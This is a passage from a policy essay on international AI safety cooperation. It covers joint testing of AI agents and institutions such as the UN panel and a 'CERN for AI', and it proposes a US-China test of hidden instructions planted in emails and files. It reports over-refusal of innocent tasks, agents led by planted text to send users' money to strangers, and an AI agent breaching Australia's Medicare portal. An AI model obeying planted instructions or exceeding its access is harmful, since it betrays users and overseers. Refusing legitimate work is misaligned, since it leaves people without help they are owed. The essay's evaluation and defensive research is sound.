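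Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be less difficult areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification suits rivals because it checks claims that have already been made. If a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for checking that figure doesn't show anyone how to train a better one. Rivals also have reason to develop these methods together because neither would trust a verification device that the other had designed alone. They can reduce the danger of backdoors by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

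Protocols are safer still, because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and which details a report should contain, without either seeing the other's models. They could also set standards for protecting model weights while each kept its own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

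Infrastructure includes testing software and large computing clusters, and the two carry very different risks. Britain and Singapore have each released testing software that anyone can inspect. A shared cluster would help researchers who can't afford their own, but a partner could use it to train a harmful model.

The risk of joint evaluations depends mostly on what they test. Testing whether a chatbot invents medical facts reveals very little, but testing how well a model attacks computer networks may require secret knowledge of attacks. The best ways to draw out an ability also often improve it. For example, telling models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers have since built it into some products.

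The ranking is a judgement, and the evidence for verification is mixed. Inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems, and a hidden backdoor in a verification device could be worse than having no device, because it would create false confidence. The case that work on protocols is safe is stronger. Bucknall and colleagues also do not compare the benefits of each area, so a project could pass all four tests and still be a waste of money. None of them is affiliated with an institution in China, where officials might weigh the same risks differently.

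### What the United States and Soviet Union measured together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure it there. The first test took place in Nevada in August, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

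The scientists measured the explosion's yield, or the energy it released. They lowered a cable into a hole near the device, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock. The speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. American officials preferred this method and Soviet officials preferred seismometers, so the scientists tried both.

The two sides shared these readings, along with information about the rock and the yields of some earlier tests, which they needed to calibrate seismic measurements. Neither revealed how its device worked, so the visitors learned very little beyond the explosion's yield, which the treaty limited. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, after agreeing on rules for measurement. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping arms control progress, though relations between the two countries were also improving for other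 reasons.

The experiment is a good model for AI research in that the partners chose a narrow question, measured the answer in two ways and kept everything else secret. But unlike bombs, some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas the Soviet and American governments owned their bombs. Finally, the 1988 scientists had a treaty limit to check. The United States and China have agreed no comparable limit on AI, so a first joint project would have to be useful without one.

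### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from rival countries have already agreed on much of what needs studying. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several AI safety institutes. All took part as individuals. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divides technical safety research into three areas.

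Risk assessment covers tests of dangerous abilities, forecasts, and studies of present effects such as deepfakes and damage to mental health. One open problem is how to build a secure testing system that keeps the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the test questions.

The second area is building trustworthy systems. Developers have to specify what they want, design a system that does it, and check that it does. The first step can fail even if the other two succeed. For example, training a chatbot to give answers people approve of may produce one that flatters them.

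Researchers who study control look for ways to monitor AI systems that are already in use, intervene when something goes wrong, and help society withstand the failures that nobody prevents.

Song and colleagues also offer a test for what competitors could share, which they call an "area of mutual interest". Research passes if a developer would want even its competitors to have the results. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders, but they share safety information because a crash can make passengers afraid of flying on any aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer that finds a way for criminals to misuse every leading model might want its competitors to fix the problem. It would be much less willing to share a technique that made its own model more capable.

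This test works better for companies than for governments. A company rarely gains from a disaster at a competitor if the whole industry then faces angry customers and stricter laws. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival country's models may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. The test is therefore most reliable for dangers that would spread to both countries, such as an engineered virus.

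Song and colleagues include risk evaluations among the promising areas, which seems to conflict with Bucknall and colleagues' ranking. The difference is small, because both groups accept that some evaluations are safe to share and that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may not be. Their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Song and colleagues took the idea of mutual interest from earlier work by Bucknall, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both papers.

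A second meeting in May 2026 produced a successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The priorities include faster repair of software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and trials of how chatbots affect mental health. A companion report covers the management of AI agents.

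The new edition gives present harms more attention and acknowledges that reducing them doesn't always require more research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science on sexual images of children fairly mature. They think the main obstacles are that companies lack common standards, don't adopt existing tools, and release models whose safeguards users can easily remove. An agreement to use existing detectors would probably help victims more than another joint study of detection.

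Both editions set priorities for research funders but do not include any funding. The money has to come from governments, companies and funds such as Britain's Alignment Project. It is also easier to agree on a list of priorities than on a joint project, because a list doesn't require deciding who will see whose data.

### What the safety institutes have tested together

Government institutes have also run tests together. The network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

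The network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested safeguards in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part. The table is based on *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

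| | Languages, February 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models | Two unnamed open models |
| Languages | Ten | Nine | Not compared |
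| Test material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking and coding puzzles |
| What they tested | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, resistance to tricks | Whether agents commit fraud or leak private data | Which settings change an agent's success |

Present harms therefore made up much of the work. The second exercise included privacy and crimes such as money laundering, and the third covered fraud, data leaks and hacking. Singapore and South Korea later tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026). These subjects are easier to work on jointly than biological weapons, which is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' criteria.

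In the language exercise, safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, including widely spoken ones such as Mandarin. Vij and colleagues found that protection was weakest against prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In several languages, such as Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions.

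Agents did worse, with the larger model passing about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Some tasks were open requests to commit a crime. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group were innocent but risky requests, such as publishing a set of posts, one of which contained a password.

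The agents didn't necessarily do harm in the other 54% and 77%. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to operate a tool, and tasks that nobody could assess still counted in the total. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. An agent with a low pass rate may therefore be dangerous, incompetent or too cautious, and a government would respond differently to each.

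### Why the results are hard to compare

Translation caused some of the problems. A translator might change a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, which would stop the tool from working. Suppose an agent leaks data in 20% of tasks in both English and Telugu, but translation errors break another 15% of the Telugu tasks. It would pass 80% in English and 65% in Telugu, even though it leaked data equally often in both.

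People also disagreed about what was safe. For instance, annotators had to decide whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins.

The exercise also used two AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automatic scoring was least reliable in languages that already have fewer tests.

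Small samples are a further problem. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues also ran each combination of model and language only once. In the cybersecurity strand, which repeated every task ten times, about half of the tasks in one set were completed on some attempts and failed on others. A single run can therefore make two equally safe systems look different. Repeating a task helped up to about five attempts and added little after that.

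The cybersecurity results also show that extra effort in testing can be wasted. One model reached its text limit on 81% of the hardest tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. Changing its instructions or removing one of its tools also made no significant difference. The choice of tasks mattered most, so two countries that used different tasks would have learned very little by comparing scores. Knowing this saves other institutes from repeating the work, even though newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

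Members did not contribute equally. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each institute did and found that the leaders of every exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and analysed the Kiswahili results, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income doesn't fully explain the difference. Adan and colleagues recommend that each partner get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Rivals would need this even more than friendly countries, because neither would accept results that only the other could reproduce.

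### The February 2026 agreement, and China's place outside it

In February 2026 the network announced points of agreement on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers by a repeatable method without a person judging each one. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) lists principles on reproducibility, transparency and test objectives. The members had not agreed on how to evaluate whole AI systems rather than models alone, or on what information evaluators should share.

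The agreement came out of a meeting that the American centre, CAISI, hosted in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI (2026) called it a "preliminary consensus" and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. In July 2026 members followed the agreement with guidance for organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses, which Australia published as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Common methods would make results easier to compare, but organisations don't have to follow the guidance. The judges' errors in the agent exercise show why people need to check automated scores.

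For rivals, the most important question is what to share. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's ISED in a series by network members, recommends giving readers enough detail to understand and trust a result. That is good advice for testing whether a model invents medical facts, but not for testing whether it can help someone with weapons.

China does not belong to the network. UK AISI (2026) lists the same ten members in its account of the network's work that year. The second and third exercises included Mandarin, but Singapore ran the main tests and Australia repeated some of the Mandarin ones. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from a Chinese institute. The network's findings about Mandarin are useful to Chinese developers, who can read the published methods, but China had no part in choosing those methods.

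Singapore's research meetings have brought together Chinese and American experts, including people whom the network leaves out. The 2026 contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under a Chinese ministry. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also contributed. Nobody on the list was from a US federal agency, so the Chinese and US governments were not equally represented.

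Admitting China to the network would be one way to change this, though members might then share less with each other. A separate project with China would be easier to start and stop. It could use the network's published methods without giving China access to anything members want to keep among themselves.

### A project that the United States and China could try

Hidden instructions to AI agents are a suitable first subject for joint research. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one message might contain text telling the agent to send her bank details to a stranger. Criminals could use this trick now, and a more capable agent that obeyed it could do far more damage. Rival countries all use agents, so they would all gain from a reliable test of whether an agent obeys such instructions.

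The project could run as follows:

1. **Get permission.** Each government names one institute and confirms in writing that its export controls and sanctions allow the work.
2. **Choose a harmless system.** The institutes pick a small open-weight model from a third country, so that they exchange no weights and neither government has to defend one of its own companies.
3. **Write the tasks.** They invent an office with fictitious staff, emails and bank accounts. Each institute writes 100 tasks in English and 100 in Mandarin, using only tricks that researchers have already published.
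4. **Agree on the scoring.** People from both institutes mark the same trial results. They keep separate counts of leaks, needless refusals and technical failures, and revise the rules until they agree on at least nine cases in ten.
5. **Run the test twice.** Each institute uses its own computers and the same settings, and runs every task five times. It deposits a sealed copy of its results before it sees the other's.
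6. **Explain the differences.** If the two sets of results differ by more than an agreed amount, the institutes look for the cause together.
7. **Publish the method.** They release the code, tasks, results and any disagreement they could not resolve.

This design does well on Bucknall and colleagues' criteria. The model is already public, the bank details are fictitious, and neither institute enters the other's network. A partner could still hide something in the shared code, but both institutes can read all the code and run it on computers that hold nothing else. With 400 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points between the institutes' results, even if each had drawn its own tasks. Because they use the same tasks, a smaller gap would also need explaining.

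Joint research is most likely to fail at the first step, because officials in either country may see political risk in any work with the other and no reward for approving it. Camp and Bachman suggest starting with expert dialogues that US national laboratories would help run. Both work at one of these laboratories, so their proposal would give their employer a role, but the laboratory also has long experience helping countries monitor agreements.

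Disagreements over scoring could also cause a breakdown, since people judged some borderline tasks differently even in the network's agent exercise. The partners can limit this by leaving out politically sensitive content and any task they can't agree on. A government might block the publication of results that embarrassed it, so the partners should settle the publication rules before the first run. For example, each government might get 60 days to check for security problems, but no right to change the other side's findings.

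Companies would also worry about antitrust action if the project later included their own models. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may deter developers from testing models together, even when the public would clearly benefit. Clear guidance from competition authorities would help. Starting with an open-weight model avoids the problem at first, since the institutes can test it without a company's cooperation.

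Success would show that two rivals can measure the same behaviour and get the same answer, but not that frontier models are safe. The next project would be harder. To test a stronger model properly, the institutes would have to draw out its best performance, using techniques that might help either country build a better model. They would do well to decide at the start which abilities they will never test together, so that a dispute over a dangerous ability doesn't end the work on fraud and leaks.

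## What kind of institution could carry out joint research?

Two institutes could run a test of hidden instructions under a short written agreement. A programme lasting years needs an organisation, and the right kind depends on the job. Summarising existing science takes experts and a small secretariat. Coordinating research means persuading national institutes to divide the work and use the same methods. A shared laboratory also needs computers, access to AI models, and an agreement on who controls the results.

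### Two bodies that summarise the science

Governments already have two international scientific assessments of AI. The table draws on the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and the UN panel's July report.

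| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for it | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| Authors | A chair and over 100 experts | 40 members serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | The Assembly appoints the members |
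| Support | Britain commissioned it and provides the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund donate; a UN office coordinates the secretariat |
| Output | An interim report in May 2024, full reports in early 2025 and February 2026 | A yearly report and shorter briefs on particular topics |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |

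Governments nominate advisers to the Safety Report, but these advisers give only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026), and governments do not approve the text. The UN panel also had full discretion over its July report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is similar to both but has less freedom, because governments approve its summaries line by line.

The UN panel represents more of the world, with members from 37 countries, but the United States opposes it. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote, then appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, AP reports, with only the United States and Paraguay against. A US diplomat said the UN had gone well beyond its proper role and objected to how it had chosen the members. The panel still includes two American professors, as well as two Chinese experts.

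The panel has worked fast, first meeting in March 2026 and publishing its report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that the members had written it in about a month and a half. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That allows extensive review, which the AI panel had little time for. The panel produced its first thematic brief even faster, releasing it unedited on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so a ministry should treat them as quick expert advice.

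Ressa also described the July report as the minimum that all the members agreed on. Such a minimum is useful to rival governments, since neither can easily dismiss it as the other side's opinion. But it doesn't show how many members think a danger is more or less serious than stated.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make the most detailed criticism. They do not accuse the panel of serving anyone's interests. Their complaint is that outsiders cannot check:

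- The July report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests.
- The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements, but the report presents a broad consensus.
- It warns that developers assess their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.
- It puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk in the foreground, and treats the harms of existing systems more thinly, without explaining how the members chose these priorities.

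The point about donors should be easy to settle. The resolution that created the panel already calls for voluntary contributions to be public, so the UN could publish the sums. The resolution also requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and to keep doing so after appointment, but it does not say that these disclosures will be public. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

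I would not accept their last point whole.

The July report has chapters on jobs, human rights and child safety, and its summary describes sexual deepfakes and chatbot-related deaths before catastrophic risks. But the topic of the first brief supports the critics. Ressa said in July that members had discussed a brief on children, but the first to appear was about AI agents and the risk of losing human control, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face was a good reason to write that brief quickly, but a published method for choosing topics would let readers judge whether the attack justified putting this topic first.

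Members' ties have also drawn objections. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it believed Russia's nominee was close to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

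One remedy is to exclude such people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. But much of the expertise is in companies. In 2011, 42% of new AI PhDs stayed in academia, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went to industry. A strict ban would leave the panel with fewer people who have seen a frontier model trained. Tucker and colleagues' alternative seems better. They propose public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules that make members step aside when a topic involves their interests. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report.

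### A political track and a scientific track

Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford researchers proposed dividing the work. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, summarises the plan. The UN would bring governments together on broad policy questions, a slow process. A separate body would assess extreme risks, rely on academic experts, report more often, and pass its findings to the UN. The proposal considered three hosts for this faster work (the OECD, the network of AI safety institutes and the International Science Council) and found no obvious choice.

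The idea responds to a real problem. The IPCC took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, while some people in the industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. A small group can also assess a technical danger without waiting for 193 governments to agree on copyright or jobs.

The plan is now partly out of date. The Safety Report resembles its faster track, but the UN panel was also quick, and the UN separated science from politics differently than the plan proposed. The panel assesses evidence without making recommendations, while governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio argued at the July briefing that mixing science and policy distorts the science, citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example.

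Duplication remains a problem, since the two assessments share a leader and much of their evidence. The Safety Report could concentrate on technical questions about frontier models, and the panel could study how AI affects different countries and the present harms that the Safety Report covers only briefly. Some overlap is still worth keeping, because the American vote and the panel's dependence on donors make it risky to rely on the UN alone.

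### Coordinating national institutes

Neither assessment includes new experiments. The network of AI safety institutes does run them, and its structure is the cheapest way to organise joint research. Each institute keeps its own staff, computers and agreements with developers, and a coordinator helps them choose common methods. A country worried about fraud can lead the work on it, while another leads on biological weapons.

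The Human Genome Project shows that joint research can work on a large scale. Twenty centres in six countries, including the United States and China, divided the human genome among themselves, and in 1996 the project's leaders agreed to release new sequences within a day. But AI safety research doesn't divide neatly into pieces as a genome does, and some of its findings, unlike the genome sequences, would help attackers if published.

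A coordinator without money also has little influence. It can't make an institute repeat someone else's experiment, useful work that brings little credit. A common fund would help, because the coordinator could pay only for work that followed the agreed methods and included at least one institute with few resources.

Choosing who would coordinate the research is harder. China is not in the network, and the United States is not in WAICO, the Chinese-led cooperation organisation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese institutions, proposes a system centred on the United Nations, but the United States has just voted against a UN panel that only summarises research. For now, Chinese and American institutes would probably have to arrange projects directly with each other.

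### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution that governments could build. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that would have to cooperate with any of these institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, much as the UN panel is now trying to do. Ho and colleagues thought this aim was worthwhile but doubted that a politically representative body could reach consensus on such a young science. For comparison, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment.

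An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they comply. States could refuse to import AI from countries without its certificate, as they refuse flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. It would use research more than produce it.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys, adapts or develops AI for people the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could also use strong models to repair software in power grids or hospitals, and could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. Ho and colleagues warn that countries that lack electricity, education and local businesses would gain little from access alone, and that a model strong enough to defend a power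 grid could probably help someone attack one.

The fourth model, an AI Safety Project, is the closest to a joint research laboratory. It would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large supply of computing power, and obtain models through agreements with developers. It would study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse, which could help prevent both fraud and catastrophe. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and wanted membership to broaden later. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could own or cheaply license anything with commercial value.

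### Laboratories with a monopoly

Some proposals go further and would stop anyone else from building the most dangerous systems. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to global public safety:

1. If the risk is negligible, each government decides for itself.
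2. If it is manageable, developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
3. If it is tolerable, only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
4. If it is unacceptable, nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist.

The third tier is meant to end the race in which companies and countries cut corners to stay ahead. A council of states, advised by a separate agency, would decide what the laboratory may train. The laboratory would also do safety research for everyone. Hardly any models would need to be trained there if AI advanced slowly and control methods improved. If AI advanced quickly without better control methods, many models would need to be trained there, and the laboratory itself would have to hold back from training the strongest.

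Most present harms would fall into the first tier. A voice-cloning service used to defraud pensioners poses no risk of global catastrophe, so this part of the plan would leave it to national law. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest separate agreements on other subjects, including manipulation and access to AI, but would negotiate the agreement on catastrophic risk first.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single developer of advanced AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. A worldwide ban would stop anyone else from building advanced AI, and the consortium's member states would share the benefits of its work. They set aside the hardest question, whether such a ban was politically feasible. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, for an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The Soviet Union refused, partly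 because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. China could raise the same objection to a consortium that began with American models.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, have suggested as a less equal model Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Countries voted in proportion to their investment, and at first the United States held a majority. A similar majority might make a joint AI developer acceptable to the United States, but it would probably also deter China from joining.

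### Plans called a "CERN for AI"

People mean very different things by "CERN for AI". The American scientist Gary Marcus called for one in 2017 to pursue research that companies were neglecting. European researchers have since used the name for a public laboratory that would help Europe catch up. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published a detailed plan for a laboratory that would develop advanced, trustworthy AI, run by European countries with partners such as Britain and Canada. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

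| Plan | Members | Main work | Computers and models | Cost | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared tests and methods | Each member's own | Members pay for their own work | The members, who publish jointly |
| AI Safety Project | A few governments, companies and civil society groups, more later | Safety research | Its own computers, developers' models | No estimate | Safety findings are public; members share commercial ones |
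| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Supplying AI to underserved countries | Models it buys or develops | No estimate | The partnership |
| CIGI joint laboratory | A core group, eventually all states | High-risk AI and safety research | The only site above a fixed limit | No estimate | A council of states |
| European "CERN for AI" | European countries and partners | Advanced, trustworthy AI | Its own | €30–35 billion over three years | The laboratory and its member governments |
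| MAGIC | States that sign | All advanced AI | The only developer above a fixed limit | No estimate | Member states |

The missing cost estimates matter because the plans differ enormously in scale. A safety laboratory can study models that companies have already paid to train, but a laboratory that trains its own has to keep paying for larger computers, or its models and findings will fall behind.

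### How far the comparison with CERN holds

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states and now has 25. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or around $1.5 billion. That would be a generous budget for safety research, more than fifteen times what Britain plans to spend each year on its AI Security Institute. But it would not be enough to fund a frontier AI developer. The four largest American companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year, or almost $2 billion a day.

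CERN's members are also mostly European. The United States and China are not members, although physicists from both countries work on its experiments. CERN shows that scientists can cooperate across political divides, but this cooperation has limits. CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

Open publication is the part of CERN's model that fits AI safety research worst. A measurement of the Higgs boson doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but a precise account of how to remove a model's safeguards might. A safety laboratory would therefore need several levels of access and people to decide who sees what, which physicists at CERN rarely argue about.

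AI also differs from particle physics in who owns the equipment, which supporters of the CERN comparison tend to overlook. Physicists needed CERN because no company owned a large particle accelerator. In AI, companies already own the machines and the models, so a public laboratory has to build its own or ask permission to use theirs. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. Researchers can develop many safety tests through the same kind of remote access that customers use. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but often not those of the newest model.

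### Objections to a shared laboratory

A joint laboratory that trains frontier models could speed up the race it was meant to slow. Unless others are banned from training such models, it is one more competitor, and its discoveries may help the rest. This is a serious objection to the European plans. The CIGI laboratory and MAGIC would avoid the problem by having a monopoly on frontier training, but a monopoly depends on detecting secret training elsewhere, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that much of the necessary technology isn't ready. A laboratory limited to safety research on existing models is less likely to speed up the race, though some safety methods also make models more useful.

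Theft of a model's weights becomes more likely as membership grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member country adds a 1% chance a year that someone leaks the weights. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with five members and about 22% with 25. Ho and colleagues propose to restrict membership, keep sensitive information in separate compartments and control how each researcher uses a model. These measures would help, but they conflict with the broad membership that would give the laboratory legitimacy. The laboratory could let every member help choose the research and see the conclusions, while letting very few people handle the weights.

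Founding an institution is slow. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, seven years after UNESCO backed the idea of a European laboratory. A study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least eight times during a five-year negotiation. Some institutions have started faster. Intelsat launched its first satellite less than a year after its founding agreement, because an American company had already ordered it, and the UN panel published a report within a year of its founding resolution. But the panel was quick partly because governments left its procedures vague, and its critics are now asking for the missing rules. A laboratory that handled dangerous models could not safely open without such rules.

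A public laboratory would have to compete for staff with companies, whose salaries it can rarely match. If it did recruit their safety researchers, it might weaken safety work at the companies, where developers make the decisions. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let researchers advise the laboratory while keeping a post at a company. That would keep them familiar with current models but bring back the conflicts of interest that affect the UN panel. Secondments from universities and national institutes would raise fewer conflicts, and the laboratory could attract people by offering computing power that universities can't afford.

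Poorer states could be left out of a joint laboratory, or admitted without a role in its work. A small group of countries decides faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that such groups find it harder to recruit other members later. Contributions based on income would make joining cheaper for poorer states. Kenya's experience in the network's joint tests suggests that a role in the work is worth more than a vote, so a laboratory should also reserve research posts and computing time for these members. They would have good reason to use them on subjects such as fraud and safeguards in local languages.

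### Which plans have money

By late 2026, governments had paid for summaries, some coordination and computers, but apparently not for an international safety laboratory. Britain supports the Safety Report, and its £27 million Alignment Project comes closest to a common research fund. The UN panel depends on donors and existing UN resources. Its members' terms run to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's future in the session beginning in September 2027.

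Projects described as a "CERN for AI" have attracted more public money than proposals for joint safety research. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres and compared the partnership behind it to CERN. That November it started RAISE, a €107 million pilot that pools resources for AI in science. Both aim mainly to strengthen European science and industry. No government appears to have funded the AI Safety Project, the CIGI laboratory or MAGIC.

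To test whether a shared laboratory is worth building, several governments could first pay for a smaller, secure facility at an existing institute. Visiting researchers would examine the weights of models a year or two behind the frontier. Developers would risk less by lending these than by lending their newest models, and the facility would not need a treaty. Half of its time could go to problems such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, and half to deception and loss of control. If developers refused to lend even their older models, governments would learn that access was the main obstacle before spending billions on a laboratory.

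## What should countries settle before an AI emergency?

A shared laboratory would take years to set up, and a serious AI incident could come first. Officials would then have hours or days to find out what had happened, warn other countries and stop the damage from spreading. A breach in 2026 showed how slowly the news can travel when nobody has agreed on the rules.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

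The three-month delay matters more than the damage. It would have been far too long if the agent had been altering medical records or copying itself to other computers, and Australian officials could not rule out either while they knew nothing about the incident.

Notification can fail in at least three ways, and the dates alone don't show which happened here. The developer may not notice what its agent has done, in which case better monitoring would help. It may notice but think the matter too small to report, in which case an agreed test of seriousness would help. Or it may see that the matter is serious but have no legal duty to tell a foreign government and no obvious office to call, in which case a reporting duty and a designated contact would help.

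Australia should also have been easy to warn, because it is an ally of the United States and both countries belong to the network of AI safety institutes. If a warning took three months to reach Australia, there is little reason to expect one to reach China any faster without a specific agreement.

### An incident from start to finish

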